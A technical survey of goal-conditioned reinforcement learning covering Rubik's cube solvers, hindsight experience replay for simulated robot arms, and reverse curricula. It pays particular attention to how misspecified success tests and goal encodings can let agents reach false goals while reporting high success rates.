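The solver, DeepCube, then combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of move sequences from the scrambled cube. It extends the tree where the network's outputs look promising, and also favours moves it has rarely tried. Once it reaches a solved cube, the program looks for the shortest route within the tree, which removes loops and shortened the median solution by three moves.

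Before DeepCube, learned solvers could reliably solve only cubes up to five moves from the solved state. In 2018, DeepCube solved all 640 test cubes, each scrambled with 1,000 random moves, in a median time of ten minutes. Its median solution was 30 moves, though every cube can be solved in 26 or fewer. A hand-designed program took less than a second per cube, but DeepCube's solution was at least as short in 55% of cases. Later solvers have far surpassed DeepCube.

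### A value that nothing fixes

Training should settle when every cube's value equals its target:

v(x) = maxₐ [ R(x′) + v(x′) ]

Suppose that some set of values satisfies this equation for every cube, and add the same constant c to all of them. The right-hand side becomes

maxₐ [ R(x′) + v(x′) + c ] = maxₐ [ R(x′) + v(x′) ] + c = v(x) + c

The new values therefore also satisfy the equation for any c. A discount factor γ below 1 would prevent this, because the right-hand side would then rise by only γc. Fixing the value of the solved cube would also prevent it. The published update does neither. When a move solves the cube, the program adds the reward of 1 to the network's current estimate for the solved cube.

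If the solved cube has value c, a cube d moves away has value c + 2 − d. *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2019) presents a successor, DeepCubeA, that instead estimates the number of moves left and sets this to 0 for the solved cube.

| Cube | Value under the published update | Moves left, as in DeepCubeA |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | c | 0 |
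| 1 move away | c + 1 | 1 |
| 2 moves away | c | 2 |
| 3 moves away | c − 1 | 3 |
| 10 moves away | c − 8 | 10 |

The constant c in the middle column is free because a move away from the solved cube has a reward of −1 and the move back has a reward of +1. The round trip therefore has a total reward of 0, which is consistent with any c.

The constant raises all 12 options equally, so it doesn't change which move looks best, but it can affect the search. In DeepCube's published search rule, each move's value score starts at 0 and changes only when the search finds a higher value beyond that move. With c = 0, only cubes one move from solved have a value above 0, so the values would give the search almost no guidance. With c = 30, every cube has a positive value, and the search can use the scores to distinguish between moves.

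McAleer and colleagues reported that training sometimes diverged or settled on a useless solution, and that they saw no more divergence after they introduced the 1/D(x) weights. The derivation shows that the free constant lets the values drift, but not that anything makes them grow. Exact sweeps of the published update over a table of values that starts at zero don't diverge. The solved cube's value alternates between −1 and 0, and its neighbours' values alternate between 1 and 0. The most likely cause of runaway growth is the neural network's errors. Each adjustment to the network changes its estimates for many cubes, and the maximum in the update tends to select overestimates. Without a fixed value at the goal, no cube has a known value that could correct the others.

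In *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2019), a later version of the work, McAleer, Agostinelli and colleagues kept the same update but gave a different explanation. They noted that value learning with neural networks often diverges because the values partway through training are rarely smooth enough to approximate well. The weights make the network concentrate on cubes near the goal, whose targets are more reliable, and those cubes then provide better targets for others. With the weights, training did not diverge in any of their tests, even though the constant was still free, since adding c to every value and every target leaves each error the same. So a free constant is not enough on its own to cause divergence.

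In *Reinforcement Learning to solve Rubik's cube (and other complex problems!)*, Lapan (2019) reimplemented the method and found that training eventually diverged, even with small learning steps and large batches. Lapan blamed the update, under which the network's values "could be anything", and set the solved cube's target to zero. Training then settled much faster. On the smaller 2×2×2 cube, with other training settings unchanged, the final error fell from 0.182 to 0.015, and the solver succeeded much more often on heavily scrambled cubes. The success rates are better evidence than the errors, which were calculated against different targets. But Lapan compared only one trained model of each kind on the small cube and had to guess many unpublished settings. The best model for the full-size cube solved scrambles of up to 12 to 15 moves and consistently failed on harder ones. The experiment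 suggests that fixing the goal's value makes training more stable, but it doesn't establish why the original runs diverged.

DeepCubeA fixes the value more firmly. Its update is

J(x) = minₐ [ 1 + J(x′) ], with J(solved) = 0

DeepCubeA replaces the network's output with 0 for the solved cube, both when it computes training targets and when it searches. The true distance is then the only solution to the training equation. DeepCubeA also differs from its predecessor in other ways, so we can't tell from its better results how much fixing the goal's value helped. For example, it computes targets from an older copy of the network and replaces that copy only when the training error is low enough. *Towards Learning Rubik's Cube with N-tuple-based Reinforcement Learning* (Konen, 2022) also replaces the estimate for the solved cube with a fixed number, in this case a positive reward.

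### Scramble counts instead of distances

DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 of its test cubes and found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. Another 36.4% of its solutions were two moves too long, and the remaining 3.3% were four too long. It uses a form of A* search, which repeatedly extends the route with the lowest total of moves already made and estimated moves left. Standard A* guarantees a shortest solution if the estimates are never too high. Agostinelli and colleagues found that DeepCubeA's estimate was too high for about a third of 100,000 sampled cubes, though by more than one move for only 2.6%.

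*A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, 2025) describes CayleyPy, a solver that does better without using backups. It scrambles a solved cube and trains a network to predict how many random moves produced each scrambled cube. It then solves cubes with beam search. At each step, it tries every move on each cube it has kept, ranks the results by predicted count and keeps the W lowest, where W is the beam width.

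| Solver | Beam width | Shortest solutions on DeepCubeA's test cubes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCubeA | (A* search) | 60.3% |
| CayleyPy, one network | 262,144 | 75.4% |
| CayleyPy, one network | 16.8 million | 97.3% |
| CayleyPy, 26 networks | 16.8 million | 98.4% |

With 26 networks, the program solves each cube 26 times and keeps the shortest solution. Each network trains on different random scrambles, so the networks make different mistakes. (One passage in the paper gives the result as 97.6% instead of 98.4%.) No attempt found the shortest solution for one of the test cubes.

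The number of moves used to scramble a cube can be greater than its distance from solved, which is the fewest moves needed to solve it. For example, turning the right face clockwise three times gives the same cube as turning it anticlockwise once, so the scramble count is 3 but the distance is 1. The count is never less than the distance, because reversing the scramble solves the cube. It can be much greater, since a cube scrambled with 1,000 moves is still at most 26 moves from solved.

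With unlimited training data, the network would learn the average count for each cube. Near the solved state, this average is close to the true distance. One example is the cube produced by a single clockwise turn of the right face. CayleyPy's scrambles never undo the previous move, so each move after the first has 11 options. A scramble reaches this cube after one move with probability 1/12. Only three sequences reach it in three moves: three anticlockwise turns of the right face, or the clockwise turn between a left-face turn and its reverse, with the left face turning in either direction first. Each has probability 1/12 × 1/11 × 1/11, which gives 1/484 in total. The one-move scramble is about 40 times as likely, so the average is only slightly above 1. Farther out, scrambles of many different lengths lead to the same cube, and the average becomes a less accurate estimate of its distance.

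Beam search can still work despite this because it uses only the ranking of the predictions. If every prediction were twice the true distance, the search would keep the same cubes. Even a wrong ranking does no harm as long as the W cubes that the program keeps include one on a good route. The search stops only when it reaches the solved cube, so a poor prediction can lengthen or prevent a solution, but it can't make the program accept an unsolved cube. Training on the counts also avoids the problem of the free constant, because the counts are fixed numbers, not the network's own estimates.

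Because of this simplicity, CayleyPy needs a large amount of search. In *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026) tested it at different beam widths. With a width of 1, which keeps only the best cube at each step, CayleyPy solved none of the test cubes. It solved 0.1% with a width of 8, 68.7% with 64 and all of them with 512.

Morozov and colleagues' method trains two policies together, one that scrambles from the solved cube and one that solves. Training pushes the two to assign matching probabilities to each route and penalises repeated visits to states. They proved that the solving policy takes only shortest routes if the average route is as short as possible. They also delete all the moves that leave the solved state, so the loop behind DeepCube's free constant can't occur. Their policy solved 47.1% of cubes by always taking its most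 probable move, and all of them with a beam width of 64. The new method mainly reduces the amount of search, since with wide beams it and CayleyPy found solutions of nearly equal length, averaging 21.20 and 21.15 moves respectively at a width of 262,144.

Another recent method shows how easily a scramble count can be mistaken for a distance. In *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, Sahay (2026) tries to prevent any overestimates, so that A* will find shortest solutions. Training fixes the solved state at 0, lowers the targets slightly and penalises overestimates 100 times as heavily as underestimates. The program then checks the network on newly scrambled puzzles, finds the largest amount by which an estimate exceeds the scramble count, and subtracts it from every estimate.

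This correction can be too small when the scramble count exceeds the distance, although Sahay argues that it is cautious because the count is never less than the distance. For example, if ten scrambling moves leave a puzzle two moves from solved and the network estimates nine, the estimate is seven too high, but the correction registers no error because nine is below the scramble count. Sahay reports no overestimates in tests on small puzzles, and up to 83% less search on the 2×2×2 cube than with a standard hand-made estimate. The training alone may have kept the estimates low enough, but the correction doesn't guarantee it.

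### A picture cube with 2,048 solved states

All these solvers have the right goal for an ordinary cube, but that goal is too broad for a picture cube, where each face carries an image. The encoding that McAleer and colleagues used records the positions of the 8 corner pieces and 12 edge pieces. It omits the six centre pieces, which never change places relative to one another but, as Lapan points out, can still rotate. A rotated centre spoils the image on a picture cube, though it makes no difference on an ordinary cube, where each centre has a single plain colour.

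Suppose someone trains DeepCube for a picture cube and keeps the same encoding. The intended goal is the single state with all six images intact, but the stated goal includes every state with the corners and edges in place. Each centre has four orientations, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, but only half of these are possible when the other pieces are in place. Each quarter turn rotates one centre by 90 degrees and moves four corners in a cycle. Returning all the corners to their places takes an even number of these cycles, so the centre rotations must add up to an even number of quarter turns. This leaves 2,048 arrangements that count as solved, of which 2,047 are false goals.

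The solver's reported success rate would still be 100%. A long scramble leaves the centres in effectively random orientations, and the solver picks its moves without any information about them, so the chance that they all end up the right way round is 1 in 2,048. In a test of 640 picture cubes, all 640 would count as successes, but the expected number with every centre the right way round would be about 0.3.

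The training record would look normal too. With the same random seed, the program would generate the same encoded cubes, compute the same targets and make the same errors as for an ordinary cube. As with the corridor's false goal, each value would reflect the distance to the nearest state that passes the test. CayleyPy's search makes up for rough predictions, but better search would only find shorter routes to the wrong pictures, because the search stops when a state passes that same test.

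Whether a more detailed encoding helps depends on which details it adds. DeepCubeA records the colour of all 54 stickers, including the centres, but a centre keeps its colour when it rotates. An encoding that also recorded each centre's orientation would show the rotated centres in the recorded end states, but the solver would still stop at false goals until the designer also changed the success test.

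The designer can also expose the error by testing the solver on a picture cube that is finished except for two centres twisted by 90 degrees. The solver would return a solution of zero moves, even though the cube is visibly unfinished. Random scrambles would almost never produce such a case.

A program for the 2×2×2 cube can have the opposite fault and reject states that most people would call solved. The cube has no centres to show which way up it is, so each arrangement of its pieces can appear in 24 orientations. Most people would accept a cube with six plain faces in any of them, but a program that accepts only one misses the other 23. Turning the left and right halves of a solved cube in the same direction only rotates the whole cube, yet this program counts the result as two moves from solved. Konen avoids this by keeping one corner fixed and treating all 24 orientations as the same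 state.

### Goals written as partial descriptions

DeepCube, DeepCubeA and CayleyPy each train for one goal state. A designer may instead want any state with certain properties, such as a cross on every face. *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming* (Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal, 2024) extends DeepCubeA to such goals. The resulting system, DeepCubeAg, represents a goal as a list of facts, such as "a red sticker is at position 12". Any state where all the facts hold is a goal state. Removing facts from the list broadens the goal, and every state satisfies an empty list.

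To create a training example for the cube, the program starts from a random state and makes up to 30 random moves. It lists all the facts that hold in the resulting state, then removes a random selection of them. The remaining facts become the goal. As in hindsight relabeling, the program has already reached the goal, but removing facts makes the goal a set of states instead of a single one. The goal-conditioned network learns, through DeepCubeA's usual backups, how many moves separate the starting state from the nearest goal state. Training never includes an unreachable goal, so the network has no basis for recognising one. Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal suggest adding unreachable goals to the training data and teaching the network to predict a very large number of moves for them.

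DeepCubeAg solved all 1,000 standard test cubes but found a shortest solution for only 35% of them, compared with DeepCubeA's 60.3%. On 500 random pairs of a starting state and a partial goal, it solved 99.4% for the cube, 100% for the sliding-tile 15-puzzle, and 99.6% for the larger 24-puzzle. A general-purpose planning program solved at most 34% of the random cube problems.

Designers don't have to write out the list of facts. They can define the goal in a logic language, where a few lines are enough to say what a cross is. DeepCubeAg then works in a loop:

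1. A logic solver finds a list of facts that satisfies the definition, and the program removes any facts it doesn't need.
2. The program searches for a route to a state in which all the listed facts hold.
3. If it finds one, it checks the complete end state against the original definition. If the state passes, the program returns the route.
4. If the state fails, the logic solver looks for a longer list that includes all the previous facts, and the search starts again.
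5. If the search finds no route, the program rules out the list and tries a different one.

The check is necessary because the definition may forbid something that the list doesn't mention. For example, the designer may want a red cross on a face with no red corners. The logic solver treats unlisted facts as false, so a list that mentions only the red cross seems to satisfy the definition. The search may then reach a state that has both the cross and a red corner. The check rejects this state, and the next list can also specify the corner's colour.

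Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal tested the loop from 100 starting states for each goal. Some tests used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid and can't pull them.

| Goal | Solved | Average moves | Average number of lists tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube: every face a single colour | 100% | 24.4 | 1 |
| Cube: a cross matching the centre on every face | 100% | 13.1 | 1 |
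| Cube: a cup pattern on four faces | 100% | 24.3 | 42.5 |
| Cube: a cup opening toward a spot on the next face | 100% | 18.0 | 27.7 |
| Cube: checkerboards on two opposite faces | 100% | 23.9 | 1 |
| Sokoban: no box can move | 100% | 35.2 | 6.4 |
| Sokoban: four boxes form a larger box | 88% | 33.8 | 1.9 |
| Sokoban: boxes at the player's four corners | 77% | 34.4 | 1.3 |

The goal in the second row is broader than the goal in the first and includes it, because a fully solved cube also has a matching cross on every face. The average solution for the broader goal is little more than half as long, because the program can stop at the nearest cube with six crosses. A designer who wanted a solved cube but had defined only the crosses might notice the error from such short solutions but, as in the corridor, would need an independent estimate of the distance.

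The lists also make some ambiguities visible. The definition of four cups doesn't specify which way each cup opens, so several arrangements satisfy it. Each list specifies particular stickers in particular places, and a designer could read it before accepting the result. But the loop returns the first reachable arrangement that passes the check, without waiting for the designer's review.

The loop can also give some evidence that a goal is impossible. Every Sokoban failure occurred because the program had ruled out all the available lists, and in the failed puzzles that the paper shows, the walls left too little room for the boxes. Such a failure is more informative than a success rate of zero because it identifies the starting state and the arrangements the program tried. It doesn't prove that the goal was impossible, because the search had a fixed limit and the program rules out a list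 whenever the search fails, even if a longer search would have found a route.

The check compares the end state with the written definition, so it can't detect a mistake in the definition itself. It is also limited to conditions that the available facts can express. DeepCubeAg's facts about the cube give only the colour at each position, so all 2,048 arrangements of the picture cube would pass. If a designer leaves out a condition that the existing facts can express, they can add a line to the definition without retraining the network. To specify how the centres are turned, the designer would have to add new facts to the encoding and retrain the network.

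## Simulated robots trained on the goals they happened to reach

A program can generate training cubes by scrambling a solved one, because every turn can be reversed. This doesn't work for a robot arm that knocks a box across a table, since running its motors backward won't bring the box back. Hindsight experience replay, the relabeling method of Andrychowicz and colleagues, lets the arm act forward as usual and then treats the place where the box ended up as a goal.

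### Hindsight experience replay, step by step

The method needs a goal-conditioned value function and an off-policy learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. For robots, Andrychowicz and colleagues used DDPG, which trains one network to estimate Q(s, a, g) and another to pick actions with high estimates. Training repeats five steps:

1. The program draws a starting state and a goal g at random, and the agent acts for a fixed number of steps in pursuit of g.
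2. The program stores each step with the goal g and a reward, which is 0 if the resulting state satisfies g and −1 if it does not.
3. It picks some additional goals, usually ones that the agent reached during the attempt. The achieved-goal map turns the reached states into goals.
4. For each additional goal g′, it recomputes the reward and stores the step again with g′ in place of g.
5. It draws random batches of stored steps and updates the networks with ordinary backups.

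The program can swap goals like this because the goal affects which actions the agent picks, but not what those actions do to the box.

Suppose the arm must push a box to within 5 cm of a point 30 cm away. It makes five moves and the box stops at 18 cm.

| Move | Box position afterward | Reward for the commanded goal (30 cm) | Reward for the final position (18 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
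| 2 | 6 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 12 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 18 cm | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 cm | −1 | 0 |

Nothing in the third column helps the learner distinguish one move from another. In the last column, backups can carry value from the fourth move to the earlier ones.

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four rules for picking the additional goals:

- *Final* uses the goal reached at the end of the attempt.
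- *Future* uses k random goals that the agent reached later in the same attempt than the step being stored.
- *Episode* uses k random goals from anywhere in the same attempt, including earlier ones.
- *Random* uses k random goals from all of training so far.

With the future rule and k = 4, the program stores each step five times, so 80% of the records have a relabeled goal. A 50-step attempt yields 250 records.

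### Pushing, sliding and lifting

Relabeling let a deep Q-network solve the bit-flipping problem for rows of up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without it. The main experiments used a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm's fingers were locked and it had to move a box to a random place on a table. In the sliding task, it had to hit a puck so that it stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, it had to lift a box to a target in the air.

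DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks in five runs of each. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states produced some progress, but only on the sliding task. With relabeling, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly. Relabeling also helped when the commanded goal was the same in every attempt, although learning was faster with varied goals. Training on many goals may therefore work better even when the designer wants only one end state.

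The choice of rule mattered most for sliding, which only the future rule solved almost perfectly. On the other two tasks, every rule except random did well. Performance was best when k was 4 or 8 and fell at higher values, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed to the shrinking share of records that kept their original goal.

They also tried rewards based on the distance between the object and the target. The arm didn't solve any task with these rewards, with or without relabeling. In some runs, it learned not to touch the box at all, because pushing it in the wrong direction reduced its reward. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, however, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) found that agents with relabeling could learn from distance rewards, but learned better from rewards of −1 and 0. They suggested that a distance reward encourages a robot hand to turn an object toward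 its target immediately, when it might do better to improve its grip first.

In the pick-and-place task, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the training attempts from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box, because they could not otherwise train a successful policy. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out these starts, and the relabeling learner failed every time. An arm that never lifts the box reaches only tabletop positions, so relabeling gives it no examples of a box in the air. Plappert and colleagues later found that the special starts were unnecessary if some targets were on the table and others in the air.

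Andrychowicz and colleagues also ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The policy had trained on exact positions and was not robust to small errors in the camera's estimate of the box's position. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in 5 of 5. This very small test measured whether the skill transferred to real hardware, not whether the goal was right.

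### Why −1 and 0 can work better than 0 and 1

A designer could equally well give a reward of 1 only once, when the agent arrives at the goal, and 0 at every other step. If V is the resulting value, with the goal itself worth 1, and the agent stays at the goal once it arrives, the value under −1 and 0 is

V′ = −(1 − V) / (1 − γ)

The two rewards differ only in scale, so they rank all actions in the same order, but they don't perform equally in practice. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Zhang and Stadie, 2022) reports significantly better results with rewards of −1 and 0. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) also uses −1 and 0 because they worked better.

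Zhang and Stadie explain the difference by treating relabeling as imitation, with the agent's own attempts serving as demonstrations. Most of these demonstrations are poor, because an attempt that reached a distant state by a roundabout route doesn't show a good way to get there. But each action is a good way to reach the state that came immediately after it. Zhang and Stadie show that Q-learning with rewards of −1 and 0 is equivalent to an objective that raises the value of each action for that next state, without assuming that the whole route was good.

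The networks' initial estimates may also contribute, since an untrained network often gives values near 0. When the reward is 0 for failure and 1 for success, 0 is the correct value for a goal the robot cannot reach, so failed actions leave the estimates unchanged. When the reward is −1 for failure and 0 for success, 0 is the value of a goal already reached, so each failed action's estimate drops and untried actions begin to rank higher.

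Neither reward changes which end states count as success, so a false goal keeps its advantage. But the choice of reward does affect the estimates for an impossible goal. With rewards of −1 and 0 and the discount factor of 0.98 that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, these estimates sink toward −50 from every starting state, which shows that training has found no route to the goal. Estimates for a possible goal that the agent has never reached would also sink toward −50. Under the other reward, an estimate of 0 could come from an untrained network.

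### What a position leaves out

In Andrychowicz and colleagues' arm tasks, a goal specifies only the object's position. The arm learned to do the pushing task with a mixture of pushing and rolling, and rolling can leave a box on a different face. That doesn't matter for a plain box, but an open box of screws could meet the goal while lying on its side, which is not what anyone would want. The policy could not have detected which face was up, because its inputs did not include the box's rotation.

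The tolerances were also generous. A pushing test counted as a success if the box ended within 7 cm of the target. The box was only 5 cm wide, so it could pass without overlapping its target position at all. For sliding, the tolerance was 20 cm and the targets lay in a square with sides of 60 cm. A puck that always stopped in the middle of the square would pass for about 35% of the targets (π × 20² / 60²). With a tolerance of 5 cm, it would pass for about 2%.

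Plappert and colleagues released benchmarks based on these tasks in OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement learning environments, and added tasks for a simulated human-like hand.

| Task | What the goal specifies | Tolerance | A state that passes but that a designer might reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: push, slide, or pick and place | Object's position | 5 cm | The object is on its side |
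| Hand: reach | Positions of five fingertips | 1 cm on average | One fingertip is 4.9 cm off and the other four are exact |
| Hand: rotate a block | Block's rotation only | 0.1 radians (about 6°) | The block has fallen from the hand and landed at the right angle |
| Hand: move and rotate a block or egg | Position and rotation | 1 cm and 0.1 radians | The object is still moving |
| Hand: move and rotate a pen | Position and direction | 5 cm and 0.1 radians | The writing on the pen faces down |

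Some of these omissions are sensible. A plain pen looks the same however it is rotated about its long axis, so requiring a particular rotation would reject good end states. The same omission would be a mistake if the pen had to show a company's name. None of the goals specifies how firmly the gripper holds the object, or anything about other objects on the table. If someone added a glass to the pushing scene and kept the same goals, the arm could knock it over without losing any reward.

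The suite's observations include the object's rotation, so a designer could add rotation to the arm's goals without giving the policy new inputs. Plappert and colleagues also proposed making the tolerance an input to the value function. An agent trained that way might be able to meet a tighter tolerance on request.

Designers must also decide when to check for success. Bortkiewicz and colleagues mainly count an attempt as successful if the agent comes close to the goal at least once, even if it then leaves, so they also report how long it stays near the goal. Two of the training objectives they compared produced similarly high success rates, but agents trained with one tended to leave the goal sooner. Someone who wants a robot to park at a charger would care about how long it stays.

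### Why relabeled attempts always succeed

Write m for the achieved-goal map and f_g(s) for the success test, which returns 1 if state s satisfies goal g. Andrychowicz and colleagues require the map to meet one condition:

f_m(s)(s) = 1 for every state s

Every state must satisfy the goal that the map assigns to it. So when the program relabels an attempt with its final state, the attempt succeeds whatever the agent did. If the arm misses the box, for example, the new goal is the box's original position, and the attempt still succeeds.

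The condition doesn't require the map to capture anything the designer cares about. For example, a programming error could make the map for the pushing task return the gripper's position instead of the box's. The program would then relabel each attempt with the gripper's final position, compare the gripper with that position and record a success. So even a 100% success rate on relabeled attempts would not be evidence that the goal is right.

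Success on commanded goals is better evidence than relabeled success, because the program chooses commanded goals before the agent acts. If the agent can put the box at targets drawn at random, it has learned to control the box's position. In the pick-and-place runs without special starts, the final rule would count every attempt as a relabeled success, but the commanded success rate was zero. Testing commanded goals can also reveal hindsight bias, since an agent that overestimates lucky actions will reach fewer goals than its value estimates predict.

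But commanded goals usually go through the same map. With the programming error above, the arm would move its gripper to each target, leave the box where it was, and still be scored as successful. Its success rate would probably approach 100%, because moving the gripper to a target is the easiest task in the suite. Plappert and colleagues warn that even partly broken programs sometimes learn this task, and that nobody should draw conclusions from it alone. The designer might notice that pushing had become suspiciously easy to learn. Measuring the box's position separately would show whether the arm had moved it to the target.

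A correct map leaves the same gap for everything it omits, such as whether the box is upright. The designer can't detect this from either success rate, so they also have to check the full end states of attempts at commanded goals.

### Contrastive learning and other newer methods

Relabeling is still common. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) lists it as a prominent way to get more from sparse rewards, alongside reward shaping and methods that learn to predict actions directly from recorded attempts.

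Contrastive learning keeps the idea of using later states as goals but drops the reward. In the version that Bortkiewicz and colleagues use, each training example consists of a state, an action and a goal taken from later in the same attempt. One network turns the state and action into a point, and another turns the goal into a point. The score f(s, a, g) is higher when the two points are closer together. For example i in a batch, training increases this fraction:

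exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ)

The sum runs over all the goals in the batch, so the network has to pick out the one that followed the action. A matching term makes it pick out the right action for each goal. The score reflects how likely the agent is to reach the goal later, and the policy learns to choose actions with high scores.

Contrastive learning had the highest success rate on most of eight simulated tasks, ahead of two standard algorithms with relabeling. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because the relabeling learners used the final rule and rewards of 0 and 1, while the future rule and rewards of −1 and 0 worked better in other experiments. Even after 300 million steps, contrastive learning succeeded only about 40% of the time on a large maze and on a task in which a four-legged robot pushes a ball.

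The contrastive score is trained without a reward, so a faulty success test can't distort it during training. As with relabeling, the training examples are correct because each goal did follow the action. The fault enters when someone commands a goal. If the goal specifies only the ball's position, the score estimates the chance of getting the ball there and doesn't penalize anything else that happens.

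*GCHR* keeps relabeling and adds two influences on the policy. One pulls it toward actions that led to the goals reached in past attempts. The other pulls it toward a mixture of the actions that an older copy of the policy would take for several goals visited during an attempt. With the same base algorithm, these additions raised the success rate over ordinary relabeling from 9% to 61% on pushing, from 11% to 35% on pick-and-place and from 18% to 76% on the hand's reaching task. The tests probably used short training runs, since Andrychowicz and colleagues had solved pushing almost perfectly with relabeling alone.

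The theory behind *GCHR* assumes that states satisfying the same goal are nearly interchangeable: the agent can get from any of them to any other, and all are about equally good starting points for other goals. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that stands in the right place but faces the wrong way. It fails when the goal specifies only where a cup of coffee should be. A full cup and a spilled one can both satisfy that goal, but the robot can serve coffee only from the full one.

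### Describing a goal by its distance from everything else

Park and colleagues propose describing a goal by how far it is from every state. If the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, the distance follows from the optimal value:

d(s, g) = log_γ V(s, g)

In the eleven-cell corridor, for example, cell 10 becomes the list of distances 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 0. Park and colleagues call this a dual goal representation. They prove that it contains enough information for an optimal policy and that it removes random noise in the observations. Two camera images of the same underlying situation get the same representation, even if their flicker patterns differ.

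An exact list would be impossibly long for a robot, so the practical version learns an approximation. It trains a value function V(s, g) = ψ(s)·φ(g), where ψ and φ are networks that turn the state and the goal into lists of numbers. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A separate policy receives φ(g) in place of the goal. On 13 simulated tasks with one learning algorithm, the average success rate was 41%, compared with 34% with unprocessed goals. The success rate for moving two cubes rose from 35% to 60%, but the rate for dribbling a ball fell from 47% to 31%.

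With camera images, the method did at least as well as the alternatives on five of seven tasks. On the other two, both button puzzles, it never succeeded, while using unprocessed goals led to success rates of 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues traced this failure to processing the current image and the goal image separately. When they did the same with unprocessed goals, success on both puzzles also fell to zero.

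The theorem about noise assumes that the designer's reward depends only on the underlying situation, so whatever counts as noise is irrelevant by definition. Suppose a robot has to photograph a bird feeder while a bird is on it, and birds come and go at random whatever the robot does. If the model treats the birds as noise, a goal image with a bird has the same representation as one without. The robot could then stop in front of an empty feeder and count as successful.

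A learned representation may also blur a detail that the robot can control, if the detail takes little effort to change. Suppose two goals differ only in whether a stove is on, and the robot can turn the knob either way in one step. Without randomness, the distances to the two goals from any state differ by at most one step. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the values differ by at most 0.01. The exact representation still separates the two goals, but a network with errors larger than 0.01 might not, even though the difference could matter more to the designer than anything else in the scene. Irreversible damage, such as a broken glass, is easier to represent if the training data includes it. No state with a broken glass leads to one with the glass intact, so the distances to those two goals differ enormously.

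Park and colleagues tested their representation by adding random noise to the goals they gave the agent. The agent handled the noise better with the representation than with unprocessed goals. This is useful when small differences between goals are accidental, but if a designer made a small change deliberately, the same robustness might cause the robot to ignore it.

### When one state achieves several goals

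Using the complete state as the goal ensures that nothing is left out, but a robot can then put a box in exactly the right place and still fail because its elbow is at the wrong angle. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) identifies this problem in learning from recorded data and relabels attempts with sets of states instead. One recorded state can then serve as an example of reaching "the box is here", with the elbow at any angle. This improved performance where irrelevant parts of the state had been holding it back, and one trained model could handle several kinds of goal. The designer still has to choose which properties define each set.

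Matthews and colleagues studied learning about all goals at once, using a setting where a single state can satisfy several goals. They adapted Craftax, a video game about gathering materials and making tools, by defining 512 goals that a program can check from what the agent observes. A single frame might satisfy "have a stone pickaxe", "have five pieces of wood" and "stand with a furnace on the right". Relabeling the frame with only one of these goals would leave the other two unused.

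They first looked for the best relabeling rule on a simpler version of the game with 136 goals. Adding one achieved goal and one random goal worked better than using only achieved goals, probably because random goals supply failures, which achieved goals never do. On the full game, relabeling improved their base algorithm only slightly, while updating every goal at each step gave a large gain. The all-goals network often did worse on easy goals because it had to divide its capacity among all 512 goals. Combining it with an ordinary goal-conditioned network fixed this and gave the best results. With only 136 simpler goals, a standard algorithm without relabeling did nearly as well.

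After a billion steps, one of the combined agents still had a success rate of 0.00 on more than half of the 512 goals. The rates alone don't show which of these goals are impossible and which the agent has yet to learn.

Comparing related goals can be more informative. The agent succeeded 81% of the time when told to have two arrows and 69% when told to have four, but only 1% of the time for one arrow or three. The goals require exact numbers, and the pattern suggests that the agent obtains arrows in pairs. A designer who asked for three arrows but meant at least three would have written a goal that four arrows don't satisfy. After training on that goal alone, the designer would see only a 1% success rate and might conclude that the task was very hard. The 69% rate for four arrows shows that the agent can get enough arrows and that the problem is the wording of the goal.

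## Training that starts next to the goal and moves away

A reverse curriculum keeps the designer's goal and changes where attempts begin, whereas hindsight relabeling changes the goal of a failed attempt. The program generates training states by moving outward from the goal, much like scrambling a solved puzzle.

### Growing the list of starting states

Florensa and colleagues begin with one state in which the task is already done, such as a ring at the bottom of a peg. This state is the seed. Training then repeats four steps:

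1. The program places the simulated robot in a state from its list of starts, which at first contains only the seed, and has it take 50 random actions. It saves every state the robot passes through. It repeats this until it has 10,000 states, then picks 200 of them at random.
2. It adds 100 starts from earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget what it has learned.
3. The agent practises from these states, with a reward only for reaching the goal, and a standard learning algorithm updates its policy.
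4. The program uses the practice attempts to estimate the success rate from each start. It keeps the starts with rates between 10% and 90%, which become the list for the next round.

The agent gets almost no reward to learn from at starts where it rarely succeeds, and it has little left to learn at starts where it usually succeeds. As it masters the starts nearest the goal, the list of starts moves farther away. The program finds new starts by taking random actions rather than randomly changing the joint angles, because even a small change to the angles can put the arm inside another object.

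Florensa and colleagues tested the method on two simulated mazes and two tasks for a seven-joint arm, the ring task and one in which the arm had to insert a key, turn it 90 degrees clockwise, push it forward and turn it back. Without the curriculum, the same learning algorithm started each attempt from a random state and succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key. Its successes came from starts where the task was nearly finished. In the ring task, about 14% of the test states already had the ring on the peg, so these alone could account for the 10%. With the curriculum, the arm learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts.

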